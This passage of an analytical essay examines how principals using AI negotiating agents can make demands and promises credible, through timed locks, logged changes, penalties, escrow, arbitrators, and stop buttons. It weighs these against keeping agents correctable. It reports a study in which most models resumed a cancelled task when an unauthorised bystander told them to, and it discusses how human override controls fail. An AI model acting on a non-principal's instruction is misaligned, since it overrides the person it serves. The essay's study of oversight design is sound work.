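If a seller always renews her agent's lock before the buyer can make a final offer, a series of one-minute locks can support the same demand as a lock of several months. A buyer who waits out the first minute finds the agent locked for another, and if he expects this to continue, he may as well pay.

The seller could correct a mistake each time she renews the lock, but a program would probably handle the renewals. She would then have to notice the mistake and intervene in the instant between two locks, so the lock would in practice be permanent.

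A mandatory one-hour gap between locks would give the baker time to read the log and correct a serial number. It would also give the pizzeria time to make a low final offer, knowing that she could accept it. A longer gap protects her better against mistakes but weakens her demand, unless a rule limits what she may change during it.

The official comment on firm offers describes them as current offers, not long-term options, and a merchant's promise to keep one open for a year is binding for only three months. Renewing the promise gives a human merchant an occasion to reconsider, which is lost if the merchant lets an AI agent sign the renewals.

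### Mistakes found inside the window

Suppose that the baker has locked her agent until Friday and notices on Wednesday that the mandate names her new mixer. She would be safe if the pizzeria waited until Saturday to accept, but its agent spotted the bargain on Tuesday and can work out from the expiry date how long it has to act.

A timed lock therefore protects against some mistakes better than others. If the baker accidentally sets her floor too high, the mixer goes unsold for a few days and she corrects the figure on Friday. But if the mistake favors the counterpart, the counterpart has a strong reason to accept before the lock expires.

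A mistaken binding offer is easier to undo in law than in software. Under the comment on section 2-205, the duty of good faith and the general law of mistake can relieve a merchant who has made a material mistake. A pizzeria that knew it was buying the wrong machine would have a weak case in court. A smart contract that transfers ownership on payment does not check for mistake or bad faith. Legal relief is slow, however, and it gives a seller who regrets her price a reason to claim that she made a mistake. She would have to prove the claim, which limits how often that will work.

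The baker can also reduce the risk by locking the agent only when it is ready to make its final demand. Until then, she can still override it while the agents discuss the mixer's age and condition. A question about the warranty on a machine she thought was ten years old may alert her to the error.

For the restaurant chain, staggering the locks is safer than starting them together. If all forty agents use last year's price list and lock at nine in the morning, buyers could accept forty bad offers before head office has read the first report. If only two lock at a time, head office can learn of the mistake from the first bad sale while it can still correct the other agents.

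## The case for allowing changes but making them visible and costly

An alternative to locking the agent's instructions for any length of time is to bind the person behind it and leave the agent open to correction. The argument for this comes from the reply, apparently by Christiano himself, in the discussion under his essay on corrigibility. It treated binding agreements and delegation to an AI as separate problems. If people have any way to bind themselves, someone who is already bound can delegate the work to a corrigible agent, and the agent doesn't need the power to disobey her.

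Suppose the baker agrees to sell the pizzeria her old mixer for $2,650 and signs a contract promising the pizzeria $300 if she sells it to anyone else before Friday. On Thursday a café offers $2,900. She can tell her agent to take the offer, and the agent will obey, but she would gain $250 and owe $300, so she probably won't. She can still correct a wrong serial number whenever she likes. The contract binds the baker whether she sells through this agent, through another one or by telephone, so the pizzeria doesn't have to examine the agent's prompt, memory or model.

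Human negotiators have long committed themselves to demands by making it painful to retreat. *Commitment Tactics* (1999) quotes Thomas Schelling's example of a union that wants $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less than $2. The officials would then lose their positions if they settled for less, and management knows it. An AI agent has no position to lose, so the penalty for retreating has to fall on the principal, and she must not be able to retreat unnoticed.

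### How a change signal works

A *change signal* is evidence that reliably tells the counterpart that the principal has revised a mandate. For the mixer, a full system could work like this:

1. **The baker signs and numbers the terms.** She separates the terms that the pizzeria may rely on, such as "no sale below $2,650", from private notes such as her true floor. The pizzeria receives version 1 with her signature. Each later version carries the next number and a hash of the version before it, so she can't quietly insert or remove one afterwards.
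2. **An outsider keeps the log.** If the baker kept it, she could show the pizzeria one history and the café another. The marketplace could record every version with the time it arrived.
3. **Changes take effect after a notice period.** If version 2 arrives at noon on Wednesday, it applies from noon on Thursday. Until then, the pizzeria can still accept the terms in version 1.
4. **Each offer carries proof that nothing has changed.** The log's keeper signs a statement that version 1 was still the latest at 14:05. The pizzeria ignores any offer that lacks a recent statement.

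The statement proves only that nobody logged a change. The baker may have sent her agent a private message, and ruling that out takes something like hardware attestation. Promises have a simpler remedy. Both sides can agree at the start that the logged version of a promise governs, and that the pizzeria may accept it by writing to the log. If the baker secretly tells her agent to refuse $2,650, the pizzeria can still form the contract by accepting through the log.

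The remedy doesn't help with a secret price cut, because the pizzeria has no wish to enforce the higher price.

Economic theory gives some support to the idea that visible contracts can work without being permanent. Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, models two competing firms whose owners hire managers to decide how much to produce. An owner can gain by rewarding her manager partly for revenue, which makes him produce more and leads the rival to produce less. If she could secretly rewrite his contract, the rival would expect her to and wouldn't reduce its output. Merzoni lets the owners renegotiate once, but the final contracts become public before the managers choose their output, so the contracts keep their strategic value. He suggests that requiring firms to deposit the contracts in public records, or to have their governing bodies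 approve them, could make them visible enough.

It matters a great deal whether the other side sees a change before or after it has to act. In Merzoni's model, the rival sees the final contract before he has to act on it. But a log entry showing that the price has risen from 40 to 75 doesn't help a buyer who has already spent 20 on inspection and transport. He needs a notice period during which he can still buy at 40. Notice can also preserve a surrogate goal. If Bob's order to stop giving in takes a day to apply, Alice can threaten to burn her money unless the agent answers within the hour, and the agent will answer under the old mandate.

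A buyer facing a firm demand wants the seller to abandon it. He makes a low offer and leaves it open until the notice period has passed and she is free to accept. Notice therefore protects commitments that the counterpart wants the principal to keep, but not those he wants her to break.

Notice can be dangerous in an emergency. Suppose the baker discovers on Wednesday that her new mixer, worth $9,000, is on offer in the log for $2,650. When she enters a correction, the pizzeria learns that it has a day left to accept. A shorter notice period would reduce the risk, but it would also give an honest buyer less time to act on terms he had relied on.

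Publishing changes can also hurt the principal by teaching the other side that pressure works. If she lowers her floor without a log, the lower price looks like an ordinary concession. If the pizzeria sees a new version appear an hour after its poor offer, it may apply more pressure. That risk discourages her from loosening the mandate, which strengthens her demands. But it also makes a harmless clarification look like weakness unless the log shows what kind of change she made.

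Merzoni's model suggests limiting who can see the log, because owners who can read and renegotiate contracts can use them to collude. They sign contracts that give each manager acceptable pay only if both firms restrict output. If one owner switches to an aggressive contract, the other firm's manager would earn too little, so he calls for a renegotiation and the firms go back to competing. Since switching gains nothing, both firms can keep output low and share the highest joint profit. Two dealers in used kitchen equipment might similarly keep prices high if each could read the other's mandates. Opening the log only to the parties in a particular negotiation would avoid most of this, but other buyers would then have no warning about a seller who often changes her terms.

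### What agent standards and agency law record

Payment systems already need some of these records, because a merchant wants proof that a customer authorised her agent's purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, uses signed digital documents called mandates. In the original design, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs an intent mandate, which has an expiry date and can limit the price and timing. A user who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact goods and price.

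Work on authenticated delegation addresses the related question of who an agent acts for and what it may do. One approach extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons, so that a user can give an agent a signed token with limited permissions and later revoke it. Digital credential systems can also publish a status list, where anyone who receives a credential can check whether its issuer has suspended or withdrawn it.

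These records provide part of a change signal. They can show that an authorisation is genuine and hasn't expired, and a status check can show that it is still valid. But they exist mainly to stop unauthorised actions, and a principal is entitled to raise her demand. A buyer can also hold a valid mandate for $2,700 and privately tell his agent to stop at $2,500. If he shows the seller the mandate to prove his agent's authority, he reveals how much he could pay. For bargaining, the record would have to prove authority for each offer without disclosing the limit behind it, and link each change to the version it replaces.

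Agency law covers cases where the counterpart never heard about a change. Under the general American rule, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its *apparent authority*. If the principal's own conduct led an outsider to believe the agent could act for her, and he still reasonably believes it, she may have to honour the deal. A firm that dismisses a human sales representative therefore has good reason to tell his customers.

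Traditional doctrine treats software as a tool of the person using it, so a court might reach the same result through ordinary contract law. The principle still fits the restaurant chain. If head office lets its orchestrator sell mixers for weeks and then withdraws the orchestrator's authority, a buyer who signs the next day has a strong claim unless they had received notice of the withdrawal.

The rule protects completed deals. If the agent has already received the new instruction and refuses to sign, the buyer has no contract to enforce, unless the earlier terms were a binding offer. The law also doesn't help a seller whose demand fails because the buyer expects her to lower it.

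### How delay preserves part of a commitment

Even a principal who is free to revise an agent's instructions may need time to do it. Bester and Sákovics (2000), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, study a seller who can bargain with a buyer directly or through an intermediary. The intermediary can break off the talks to renegotiate his contract with the seller, but the delay is costly, which prevents renegotiation from wiping out the whole benefit of using a delegate. There are always gains from delegation if the players are patient enough. Gabrielsen and Roth (2004), in *Delegated bargaining and competition*, say the benefit survives whenever renegotiation has a positive cost.

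A much simpler, invented example roughly shows why. Suppose that a buyer and seller who bargained directly would split a surplus of 100 evenly. The seller instead sends an agent instructed to accept no less than 55. The buyer can accept this floor and keep 45, or hold out until the seller revises it. If the revision costs a tenth of the surplus and the two then split the remaining 90, the buyer also ends up with 45. He has no reason to hold out, so the seller gains 5 compared with bargaining directly. If a revision costs only 1% of the surplus, the highest floor the seller can maintain is 50.5.

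The effect depends on the seller having some bargaining power. Against a buyer who makes a single final offer, the same delay has almost no effect. An offer of 1 is still worth 0.9 to the seller after the delay, which is better than nothing, so she revises the floor and accepts.

AI agents make this protection very weak. The baker would sell for as little as $2,400 and the pizzeria would pay up to $2,700, so they have $300 to divide. If waiting costs 1% of that a day and the baker can edit her agent's prompt in a minute, that one-minute delay raises the price she can hold out for by about a tenth of a cent. A three-day notice period would raise it by about $4.50.

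Bester and Sákovics also extend their model to a market where the parties search for trading partners, and find that the seller gains less from delegation when search is more efficient. This is another reason to expect less from delay when AI agents bargain, because a pizzeria's agent can write to twenty other sellers while the baker's agent waits for new instructions.

### Why a bargainer might want retreat to be expensive

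A principal can deliberately make revisions more costly. In Muthoo's (1996) *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, two bargainers each commit to a share of a cake and can later revoke the commitment at a cost. Under certain assumptions about the costs, a bargainer's share rises with her marginal cost of revoking, which is the cost of retreating a little further.

*Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) gives a version that is easy to work through. Both sides announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands together fit within the surplus, the deal is done. If they don't, each side decides whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other has left for it. If both stick, both get nothing. A side that accepts incurs a fixed penalty for each unit by which it falls short of its own demand.

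Suppose a seller and a buyer are splitting a surplus of 100, and lowering a demand costs the seller 3 per unit and the buyer 1. The seller demands 70 and the buyer 50, which exceeds the surplus by 20. If the seller lowers her demand by 20, she receives 50 but pays 60, so she would rather have no deal. If the buyer lowers his by 20, he receives 30 and pays 20, which leaves him 10. The buyer therefore gives way, but he would have kept all 30 if he had asked for 30 at the start.

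Asking for too much weakens this advantage. If the seller demands 95, the buyer can believably demand 20, because retreating would get him only 5 and he would pay a penalty of 15. The seller still gains by retreating, since she would receive 80 and pay 45, leaving her with 35. She could have had 80 without a penalty by asking for it at the start.

In Dutta's model, two such demands are in equilibrium when they add up to exactly 100 and neither side can profit from this kind of squeeze. If *k* is the seller's cost per unit and *m* is the buyer's, the seller's share lies between 100*k*/(1 + *k* + *m*) and 100(1 + *k*)/(1 + *k* + *m*).

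| Seller's cost per unit | Buyer's cost per unit | Seller's possible share of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 33 to 67 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 to 80 |
| 9 | 1 | 82 to 91 |
| 9 | 9 | 47 to 53 |

A negotiator gains a lot if it alone can make backing down costly for itself. If both sides make backing down equally costly, the range of possible deals narrows around an even split and neither gains an advantage. As the costs grow very large, only their ratio matters, so a seller whose cost is twice the buyer's gets two thirds of the surplus.

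*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extends the analysis to repeated rounds, in which the parties make fresh demands whenever neither backs down. If the bargainers always abandon a plan that both would rather replace, they agree immediately. In other equilibria, they start with extreme demands that soften over time, and agreement is delayed. Both papers assume that the parties know each other's costs, which is a lot to assume of the baker and the pizzeria. This is also why a cost has to be visible. A penalty that the pizzeria hasn't heard of can't affect what it asks for, but the baker would still have to pay it.

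Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* models parties who try to commit beforehand but may turn out to be free to compromise. As both sides' power to commit approaches zero, the outcome approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula based on each side's bargaining strength and what it would get without a deal. On this account, an unreliable penalty for changing instructions would lead to nearly the same outcome as ordinary bargaining.

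### How large a penalty has to be

Dutta's results assume that both sides commit at once. In the example where the buyer makes a final offer, the seller needs a much harsher penalty. Suppose she has announced a floor of 70, and revising it brings a penalty *L* if somebody detects the change, which happens with probability *d*. The expected penalty is *dL*. The buyer could offer as much as 69, so an expected penalty of 70 is enough to make accepting any offer below the floor worse for the seller than no deal. If *d* is 0.8, *L* must be 87.5 to produce that expected penalty.

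A penalty that is too small doesn't help the seller. With *L* at 50 and *d* at 0.8, the expected penalty is 40. The buyer offers 41, the seller revises her floor to accept it, and she keeps 1 on average, the same as she would with no commitment. The buyer keeps 59 instead of 99, and the other 40 goes to whoever collects the penalty.

If the buyer collects the penalty, he gets the full 99 again. He pays 41 and expects 40 back, so he has a good reason to provoke the revision. Even a penalty of 87.5 fails if it goes to him, because he can offer 1 and promise to waive the penalty. The seller accepts because 1 is better than nothing.

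Paying the penalty to a charity is better but not foolproof. Because the charity gets nothing if the seller stands firm, the charity might agree to accept 10 instead of the full sum. The buyer then offers 11, and the seller again keeps 1. For the penalty to support a demand, the money should go to someone who can't make such a deal, or a smart contract should destroy it.

This penalty would be hard to write into an ordinary contract, because American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is unreasonably large compared with the harm from a breach. When a seller lowers her price, the buyer suffers no harm. The seller would have to hand over the money in advance, under rules that don't depend on a court to collect it.

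Penalties work better against a seller who raises her price. In the earlier example, the buyer spends 20 because the seller has announced that she will accept 40. She could gain 59 by raising the price to 99, so a penalty of 59, if it is certain to be imposed, removes the temptation. The penalty should go to the buyer. Even a payment of 20 would be enough for him to go ahead, since if she raised the price to 99, it would cover what he spent and he would still come out 1 ahead. He would also have every reason to report the change, so detection is close to certain. The contract does need to limit the penalty to changes that make his terms worse, or he could collect it whenever the seller corrects a typing error.

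A secret price cut is much harder to detect, because both the buyer and the seller want to hide it. The pizzeria can pay the baker $2,650 on paper and get $200 back as a "delivery allowance". The baker would accept as little as $2,400, so to make her demand for $2,650 credible, she needs to face an expected penalty of about $250 for cutting the price. That means a penalty of $312.50 if four in five secret cuts are detected, but $1,250 if only one in five is.

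The great advantage of a penalty over a lock is that it still allows changes in an emergency. If the baker finds that her agent is about to sell the new mixer, she pays the $312.50 penalty to avoid a $6,350 loss. She has no such reason to pay it just to accept $2,450 for the old mixer. The penalty therefore separates serious mistakes from second thoughts about price, without anyone having to judge which is which. But it also leaves small mistakes uncorrected. If the mandate wrongly included a $150 cover with the mixer, she would let the pizzeria have it rather than pay $312.50.

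Reputation can act as a penalty that nobody has to enforce. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (Cai and Cont, 2001) suggests that a seller can credibly refuse to renegotiate a delegate's contract if the seller deals repeatedly with different customers or employs several delegates for similar sales. The restaurant chain fits this description. If it gives way on one mixer and later buyers find out, they will make low offers for the others. This threat weakens as the stock runs down and disappears when the chain sells its last machine, unless it expects to sell equipment again.

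Standing firm can prevent deals that would have benefited both sides. In Cai and Cont's model, the seller doesn't know what the buyer would pay, so she sets a minimum price that some buyers can't meet. In one numerical example, there is a 39% chance that the minimum prevents a deal between her delegate and the buyer, and 16% of the total surplus is lost. The seller still expects to earn over 65% more than she would without the commitment. Her gain explains why a principal might accept a penalty for changing her mind, and the lost deals are a reason to keep that penalty no larger than necessary.

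Another way to make a change costly is to interfere with the renegotiation itself. Courts won't usually enforce a clause that forbids the parties from changing their own contract. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025), in *Mediated Renegotiation*, cite a 1919 judgment by Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." They design a contract that leaves the parties free to renegotiate but makes it unattractive:

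1. An employer proposes new terms to a worker after she has chosen how hard to work.
2. Before answering, she privately reports the proposal to a mechanism that both parties accepted at the start.
3. The mechanism draws lots and makes her existing terms either better or worse, and tells only her which.
4. She takes the new terms only if her existing ones got worse. The lottery is set so that this costs the employer more, on average, than renegotiation could gain him.

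He can't avoid the problem by adjusting his proposal, since he doesn't know whether she reported it. Attar and colleagues show how smart contracts could run the mechanism without a trusted third party. But the mechanism relies on a worker who has her own interests and can reject the new terms. The baker needs nobody's agreement to rewrite her agent's prompt. The mechanism might suit a principal who hires an outside company to negotiate, if the company's fee depends on the terms of its contract.

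### Escrow

A penalty works only if the principal can pay it. *Escrow* solves this problem by having someone else hold the money or goods until a stated condition is met. The escrow proposed in the discussion of Nisan's story was a simple box that releases its contents under fixed conditions nobody can change, which lets the agent itself stay corrigible.

The baker could put $312.50 in escrow until Friday, to be destroyed if the log shows a sale below $2,650 and returned to her otherwise. In an emergency, she could correct the mandate and lose at most the deposit. She would risk more by putting the mixer itself in escrow, but she would have a practical safeguard that a prompt lacks, because she would notice something was wrong when the warehouse's driver came to collect the machine she uses every morning.

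The box can react only to information it receives. If the deposit depends on the log, $200 in cash handed over in the pizzeria's car park won't affect it. If the warehouse holds the mixer and releases it only when $2,650 arrives, the baker can still return some of the money afterwards. To prevent that, the warehouse would also have to hold the payment, and for longer than the pizzeria was willing to wait for its refund.

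### An outside judge

Agreements between AIs sometimes need an enforcer that neither side controls. The reply that separated binding agreements from delegation called such an enforcer a "treaty AI" and described it as a bit scary, because neither party could correct it. The same reply suggested letting a judiciary correct it instead. The judges would step in only when something went wrong, so they wouldn't have to be fast or cheap enough to enforce the agreement themselves.

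In the mixer example, an arbitrator could decide whether the baker may withdraw from a binding term without paying the penalty. The purchase invoice for the new machine, her advertisement for the old one, and the mandate with the wrong serial number would be good evidence of a mistake. If she could show only that the pizzeria's offer was lower than she had hoped, the arbitrator would refuse.

The agents may complete the sale in seconds, long before the judge has read the file. He is therefore most useful when escrow holds the mixer and the money until he rules. He offers less protection if the agent has already disclosed a secret.

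A lenient judge would undo the commitment. A price floor of 70 fails once the buyer thinks the chance of a revision is above about 30%, so a judge who approved 40% of requests to lower a price after a poor offer would make the floor ineffective. The judge can still be lenient about correcting mistaken serial numbers if buyers can tell those corrections from price cuts. Publishing the judge's reasons would help them tell the difference.

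Secret changes reach the judge only if someone complains. A pizzeria that loses a promised mixer will complain, and so will Alice if Bob breaks a binding promise to let his agent decide, but nobody will complain about a secret discount. An arbitrator could audit a random sample of sales, which would raise *d* and allow a smaller penalty, but he would need access to bank records as well as the log.

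The reply also acknowledged that setting up the judiciary raises the original questions again. If the marketplace appoints the arbitrator, it has more reason to please a chain that sells forty machines through it every month than a pizzeria that buys one. The two sides could each choose an arbitrator and let those two choose a third, as parties to commercial disputes often do, but that would cost more than a used mixer is worth.

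### Overrides that need everyone's consent

In the discussion of Nisan's story, a reader suggested keeping the AI corrigible but requiring all the human parties to an agreement to consent to any override. The reader argued that corrigibility matters mainly for correcting catastrophic errors. Requiring consent works well for errors that hurt everyone. If an outsider's prompt injection has led both agents to send the payment to a stranger's account, the baker and the pizzeria will both approve a correction at once, as long as both are available.

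This rule makes secret changes difficult if the software accepts only instructions signed by both sides. However, like a lock that both sides can open, it protects promises and surrogate goals but not demands, because the pizzeria will always sign a price cut.

When a mistake favors one side, the rule lets that side veto the correction. A pizzeria about to get a $9,000 mixer for $2,650 can refuse to sign, or ask for several thousand dollars to sign. With more parties, any one of them can do the same. If an arbitrator can approve an obvious correction over the pizzeria's objection, the baker has little reason to pay the pizzeria to sign.

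## Does a power to stop do the same damage as a power to rewrite?

Hammond and colleagues suggested that some commitments are credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene. But the baker can intervene in two different ways, by stopping her agent or by giving it new terms. If the power to stop does little harm to a commitment's credibility, she could give up the power to rewrite the agent's mandate and still stop it when it is about to sell the wrong mixer.

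Formal models of delegation don't always include such a power. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), for example, assumes that each principal delegates fully, so only the agents can act. The answer here is therefore an inference from the invented examples, not a published result. It starts with a final stop, after which this seller never sells this item to this buyer.

| Override | Demand for a high price | Threat that is costly to carry out | Promise not yet performed | Surrogate goal |
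| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final stop | Survives | Fails, unless the harm happens automatically | Fails, unless someone else performs it | Fails if the stop comes before the concession |
| Pause, then the same mandate | Survives | Survives, but late | Fails if the pause outlasts the due date | Fails if the threat's deadline passes during the pause |
| Loosen the floor | Fails | Weaker, because the threatener may settle for less | Survives | Survives, because Bob has no wish to concede more |
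| Tighten the floor | Firmer, but the counterpart doubts that paying will close the deal | Weaker, because paying may bring a second demand | Fails if it worsens the promised terms | Fails, because the agent now refuses |
| Stop, then restart on new terms | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Why a demand survives a final stop

Suppose the seller's agent has a floor of 70 out of 100 and is about to refuse the buyer's offer of 1. The seller gets 0 whether she lets the agent refuse or stops it, because stopping it also means there is no deal. She can't collect the 1 by stopping the agent, so the buyer gains nothing from knowing she has a stop button. He offers 70, as he would to an agent that nobody could stop.

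A stop can still hurt a buyer who has spent money. In the earlier example, he pays 20 for inspection and transport because the seller has announced that she will accept 40. If she then stops the agent, he loses the 20. If she instead raises the price to 99, he pays it and loses 19. But raising the price earns her another 59, while stopping loses her the 40 she was about to receive. He therefore has to worry about a stop only if she might find a better buyer or decide to keep the goods. He should spend the 20 unless he thinks the chance of a stop is above two in three.

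### Threats and promises

Suppose the pizzeria's agent threatens the baker with bad reviews unless she sells the mixer for $2,200, and arranging the reviews would cost the pizzeria $50. Once she has refused, posting the reviews won't get the pizzeria a cheap mixer, so it saves $50 by stopping its agent. A baker who expects this can ignore the threat.

Losing that threat would bother few people, but the power to stop an agent also weakens more reasonable threats. A customer who has told her internet provider that she will complain to the state may not want to spend an evening filling in the form. Hammond and colleagues made their remark about human intervention while discussing threats meant to deter harmful behaviour. The remark holds for those threats even if the human can only stop the agent, but it is too broad if applied to demands.

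A threatener can get around the stop by making the harm automatic. The pizzeria could schedule its reviews to appear on Friday unless its agent withdraws them. Stopping the agent would then let the reviews appear. A safe stop has to cancel anything the agent has already started or scheduled, as well as prevent new actions.

Whether stopping an agent breaks its promise depends on what the promise requires. If the baker's agent has promised to have a drive belt fitted on Thursday, a stop on Wednesday prevents it from ordering the work. But a stopped agent still keeps a promise not to tell other buyers how much the pizzeria can pay.

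The baker may also still owe the pizzeria the belt after she stops the agent. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, argue that a promise can be cancelled only by the person it is owed to, someone that person has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises. A manager can't cancel an agent's promise to her subordinate merely because of her rank. They study an assistant in a workplace chat, but the idea also applies to the mixer. The baker needs to be able to switch off her agent at any moment, but that power need not include the right to cancel what it promised the pizzeria. If a contract or a deposit holds her to the promise, she can still stop the agent in an emergency and settle what she owes afterwards.

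### Why a surrogate goal doesn't survive

Bob can block a concession to Alice's surrogate threat without rewriting his agent's instructions, by stopping the agent before it gives up the $600 market. If she had threatened the ads instead, he would have had less reason to interfere, since he would be risking $800 of damage to save $600.

Alice therefore meets more resistance when she chooses the harmless threat. This violates a condition that DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, calls participation independence. (A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that makes every party better off whatever their original strategies were. Surrogate goals are one kind.) Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had declined to take part. Otherwise, the other side may be better off declining.

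Bob can tolerate a small chance of a stop if he first makes the surrogate threat slightly more attractive to Alice. Suppose his agent would give in to seven out of ten threats to burn money but only six out of ten threats to run ads. Alice does at least as well by threatening to burn money as long as Bob stops no more than one in seven of his agent's concessions to that threat. If the agent would give in to both threats equally often, any chance of a stop makes her prefer to threaten ads.

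Even one stop may affect later threats. Tobias Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that rivals who judge an agent's values mainly by its actions will tend to believe in its original goal but not its surrogate goal, because the agent normally doesn't spend resources on the surrogate goal. A rival who has seen Bob stop a concession over burning money has further evidence that Bob doesn't care about the burning.

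A pause can have the same effect if Alice sets a deadline. So can a rule that the agent must get Bob's approval before it concedes, because his silence then counts as a refusal. In an extreme example from DiGiovanni, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a war between AIs wipes out humanity, and the AI is left unable to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot check in with humans. Bob's case is much less drastic, but if he is on a long flight when the threat arrives, the approval rule keeps his agent from conceding even though nobody chose to stop it.

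### Stopping and starting again

The arguments for the final stop all depend on its being final. Suppose the baker's agent refuses $2,450 for the old mixer. The baker stops it, and ten minutes later a new agent offers the pizzeria the same mixer for $2,450. Each agent followed its own mandate exactly, but replacing one with the other lowered the baker's minimum price.

A buyer who expects a restart on softer terms will make the low offer and wait for the second agent. A demand for 70 fails once he thinks the chance of such a restart is above about 30%, which is the same threshold that applies to any revision. Stopping an agent and restarting with a new mandate is therefore a revision, even if it has a different name in the software.

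One remedy is a waiting period before the seller can return. It has to last as long as a timed lock that would hold the same demand. For a floor of 70, that is 120 days if delay costs the buyer 1% a day. An overnight cooling-off period would give the baker time to think, but it would barely help her hold to her demand.

A permanent bar on re-entry protects the demand completely, but it also punishes honest corrections. If the baker stops the agent because it is selling her new mixer, she saves $6,350 but can never sell the pizzeria her old one. That sale, at $2,650, would have gained her $250 and the pizzeria $50. If a café will give her $2,500 for the old mixer, the bar costs her only $150. She should press the button in either case. But like a penalty, the bar leaves small mistakes uncorrected. If she had no other buyer, she would rather lose the $150 cover than the $250 gain from the sale.

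A narrower rule would let her return at once if she asks at least as much as before. She could correct the serial number and offer the old mixer at $2,650. The buyer couldn't hope for a lower price, so he would have no reason to provoke the stop. To protect a buyer who has relied on her terms, the rule would also have to forbid a higher price, so she could change only the description.

This rule doesn't help when the mistake is the price itself, such as a floor of $24,000 instead of $2,400. A new description can also hide a discount. For example, the baker could return with the old mixer and a $200 set of bowls, still at $2,650. Somebody would have to decide which changes are corrections, and that would again require the outside judge, with his costs and delays.

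Any bar has to apply to the principal and the item, because she can start a new agent for almost nothing. It also can't depend on the agent's own judgment. In one part of the test by Wei et al., a colleague cancelled her request, and a bystander then told the assistant to go ahead. With no policy on who could cancel, five of the six models obeyed the bystander in 67% to 100% of runs. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, obeyed in 8%. Most models acted without waiting for the condition attached to the original request to be met.

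A paragraph explaining who could cancel a request reduced the rate of obeying to 11% for Qwen3.8-27B, but two smaller models still obeyed about nine times in ten. The test involved cancelled tasks, not agents switched off during a negotiation. Still, the results suggest that telling an agent not to resume may be unreliable, so the software that holds the signing key should refuse the restart.

### What the stop is worth

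Even a demand that survives a stop may not be worth making if the mandate behind it is dangerous. Suppose a lock gains the principal 70, but there is a 1% chance that the mandate contains a mistake costing 10,000. The expected loss is 100, so a lock without a stop leaves her 30 worse off on average. If she keeps a stop and catches nine in ten bad cases, the expected loss falls to 10 and she is 60 better off on average.

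The answer changes with the figures:

| Chance of a harmful mandate | Cost if nobody stops it | Net result with no stop | Stop catches half | Stop catches nine in ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,000 | +60 | +65 | +69 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | +20 | +45 | +65 |
| 1% | 10,000 | −30 | +20 | +60 |
| 5% | 10,000 | −430 | −180 | +20 |
| 10% | 10,000 | −930 | −430 | −30 |
| 1% | 100,000 | −930 | −430 | −30 |

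If a harmful mandate could lose her 10,000, the lock without a stop is worthwhile only if fewer than 0.7% of mandates are harmful. A stop that catches nine in ten harmful mandates raises that limit to 7%. If 1% of mandates are harmful, she needs to catch at least three in ten of the harmful ones to break even.

These results compare the lock with not negotiating at all. If she would otherwise use an agent with every override open, she should expect almost no gain from bargaining against a buyer who makes the final offer, and a loss of 10 from the mistakes she misses. The lock without a stop, at −30, is about 20 worse. But if she would catch only half the bad mandates, she would lose 50 with the open agent, and the lock without a stop would be better. For a demand, a lock with a final stop is better than either, because it keeps the 70 and still lets her catch mistakes.

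She will sometimes stop a good deal by accident. If she does so one time in ten, the +60 in the main example falls to about +53, which is still far better than −30. Averages can mislead a principal who couldn't survive the worst case. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost 10,000 shouldn't treat a 1% chance of that loss as an ordinary cost of 100.

Bob does have to choose between the stop and his surrogate goal, because the stop undoes the goal. In the earlier example, the goal saved him $2,400 over ten threats, or $240 per threat. Suppose each threat carries a 1% chance that his agent's mandate is harmful, and that he would stop the agent in nine out of ten of those cases. He should then give up the stop only if the worst mistake would cost less than about $27,000. He can make a loss above that amount less likely by limiting what the agent has the authority to sign away. If it can give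 up the local market but not the rest of the business, he can calculate the most that a locked agent could lose him.

An automatic stop may offer Bob a compromise. In the flash crash of May 2010, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and the markets paused trading. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses when AI systems' behaviour passes certain thresholds. Bob's agent might halt whenever its concessions in one day exceed $5,000. Alice can read the rule and see that a $600 market won't trigger it. Bob can't trigger the stop at will, so he can't use it to escape a particular surrogate threat. The rule would stop an agent that was making very large concessions, but not one that gave up the wrong $600 market.

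### When the stop comes too late

The expected-loss calculation assumes that a stop prevents the harm. A stop can't do that once the agent has signed the contract or sent the money, so the share of mistakes a principal catches in time depends on how soon she checks.

Suppose the agent signs ten minutes after a bad deal appears in the log, and the baker checks the log once an hour. Even if she recognises every mistake she sees, she will catch only one in six in time. If there is a 1% chance of a bad deal that would lose her 10,000, a lock that gains her 70 then leaves her about 13 worse off on average. She breaks even if the agent has to wait 18 minutes before signing, and catches nine in ten mistakes if it has to wait 54. The delay doesn't weaken her demand, because she can only use it to give up the sale, not to change the terms.

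She may catch fewer than that. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. A request for approval may be too technical to understand or arrive after the decision that mattered. People who receive too many requests can start approving them out of habit.

Some harms continue after the agent has stopped. If it has told the pizzeria that the baker would accept $2,400, the pizzeria will still know that. If it has hired someone, that person may carry on with the job. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a service through which an agent can find people, offer them paid tasks, and release the payment from escrow. If a courier had already left with the baker's new mixer, she would have to phone him herself, because stopping her agent wouldn't turn him back.

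An agent's permissions can also outlast the conversation in which it received them. A useful stop should therefore include revoking the agent's keys, canceling its scheduled payments, and telling the counterpart that it can no longer act for her. Otherwise, another program could use the same keys, or the pizzeria could reasonably keep relying on the agent's authority.

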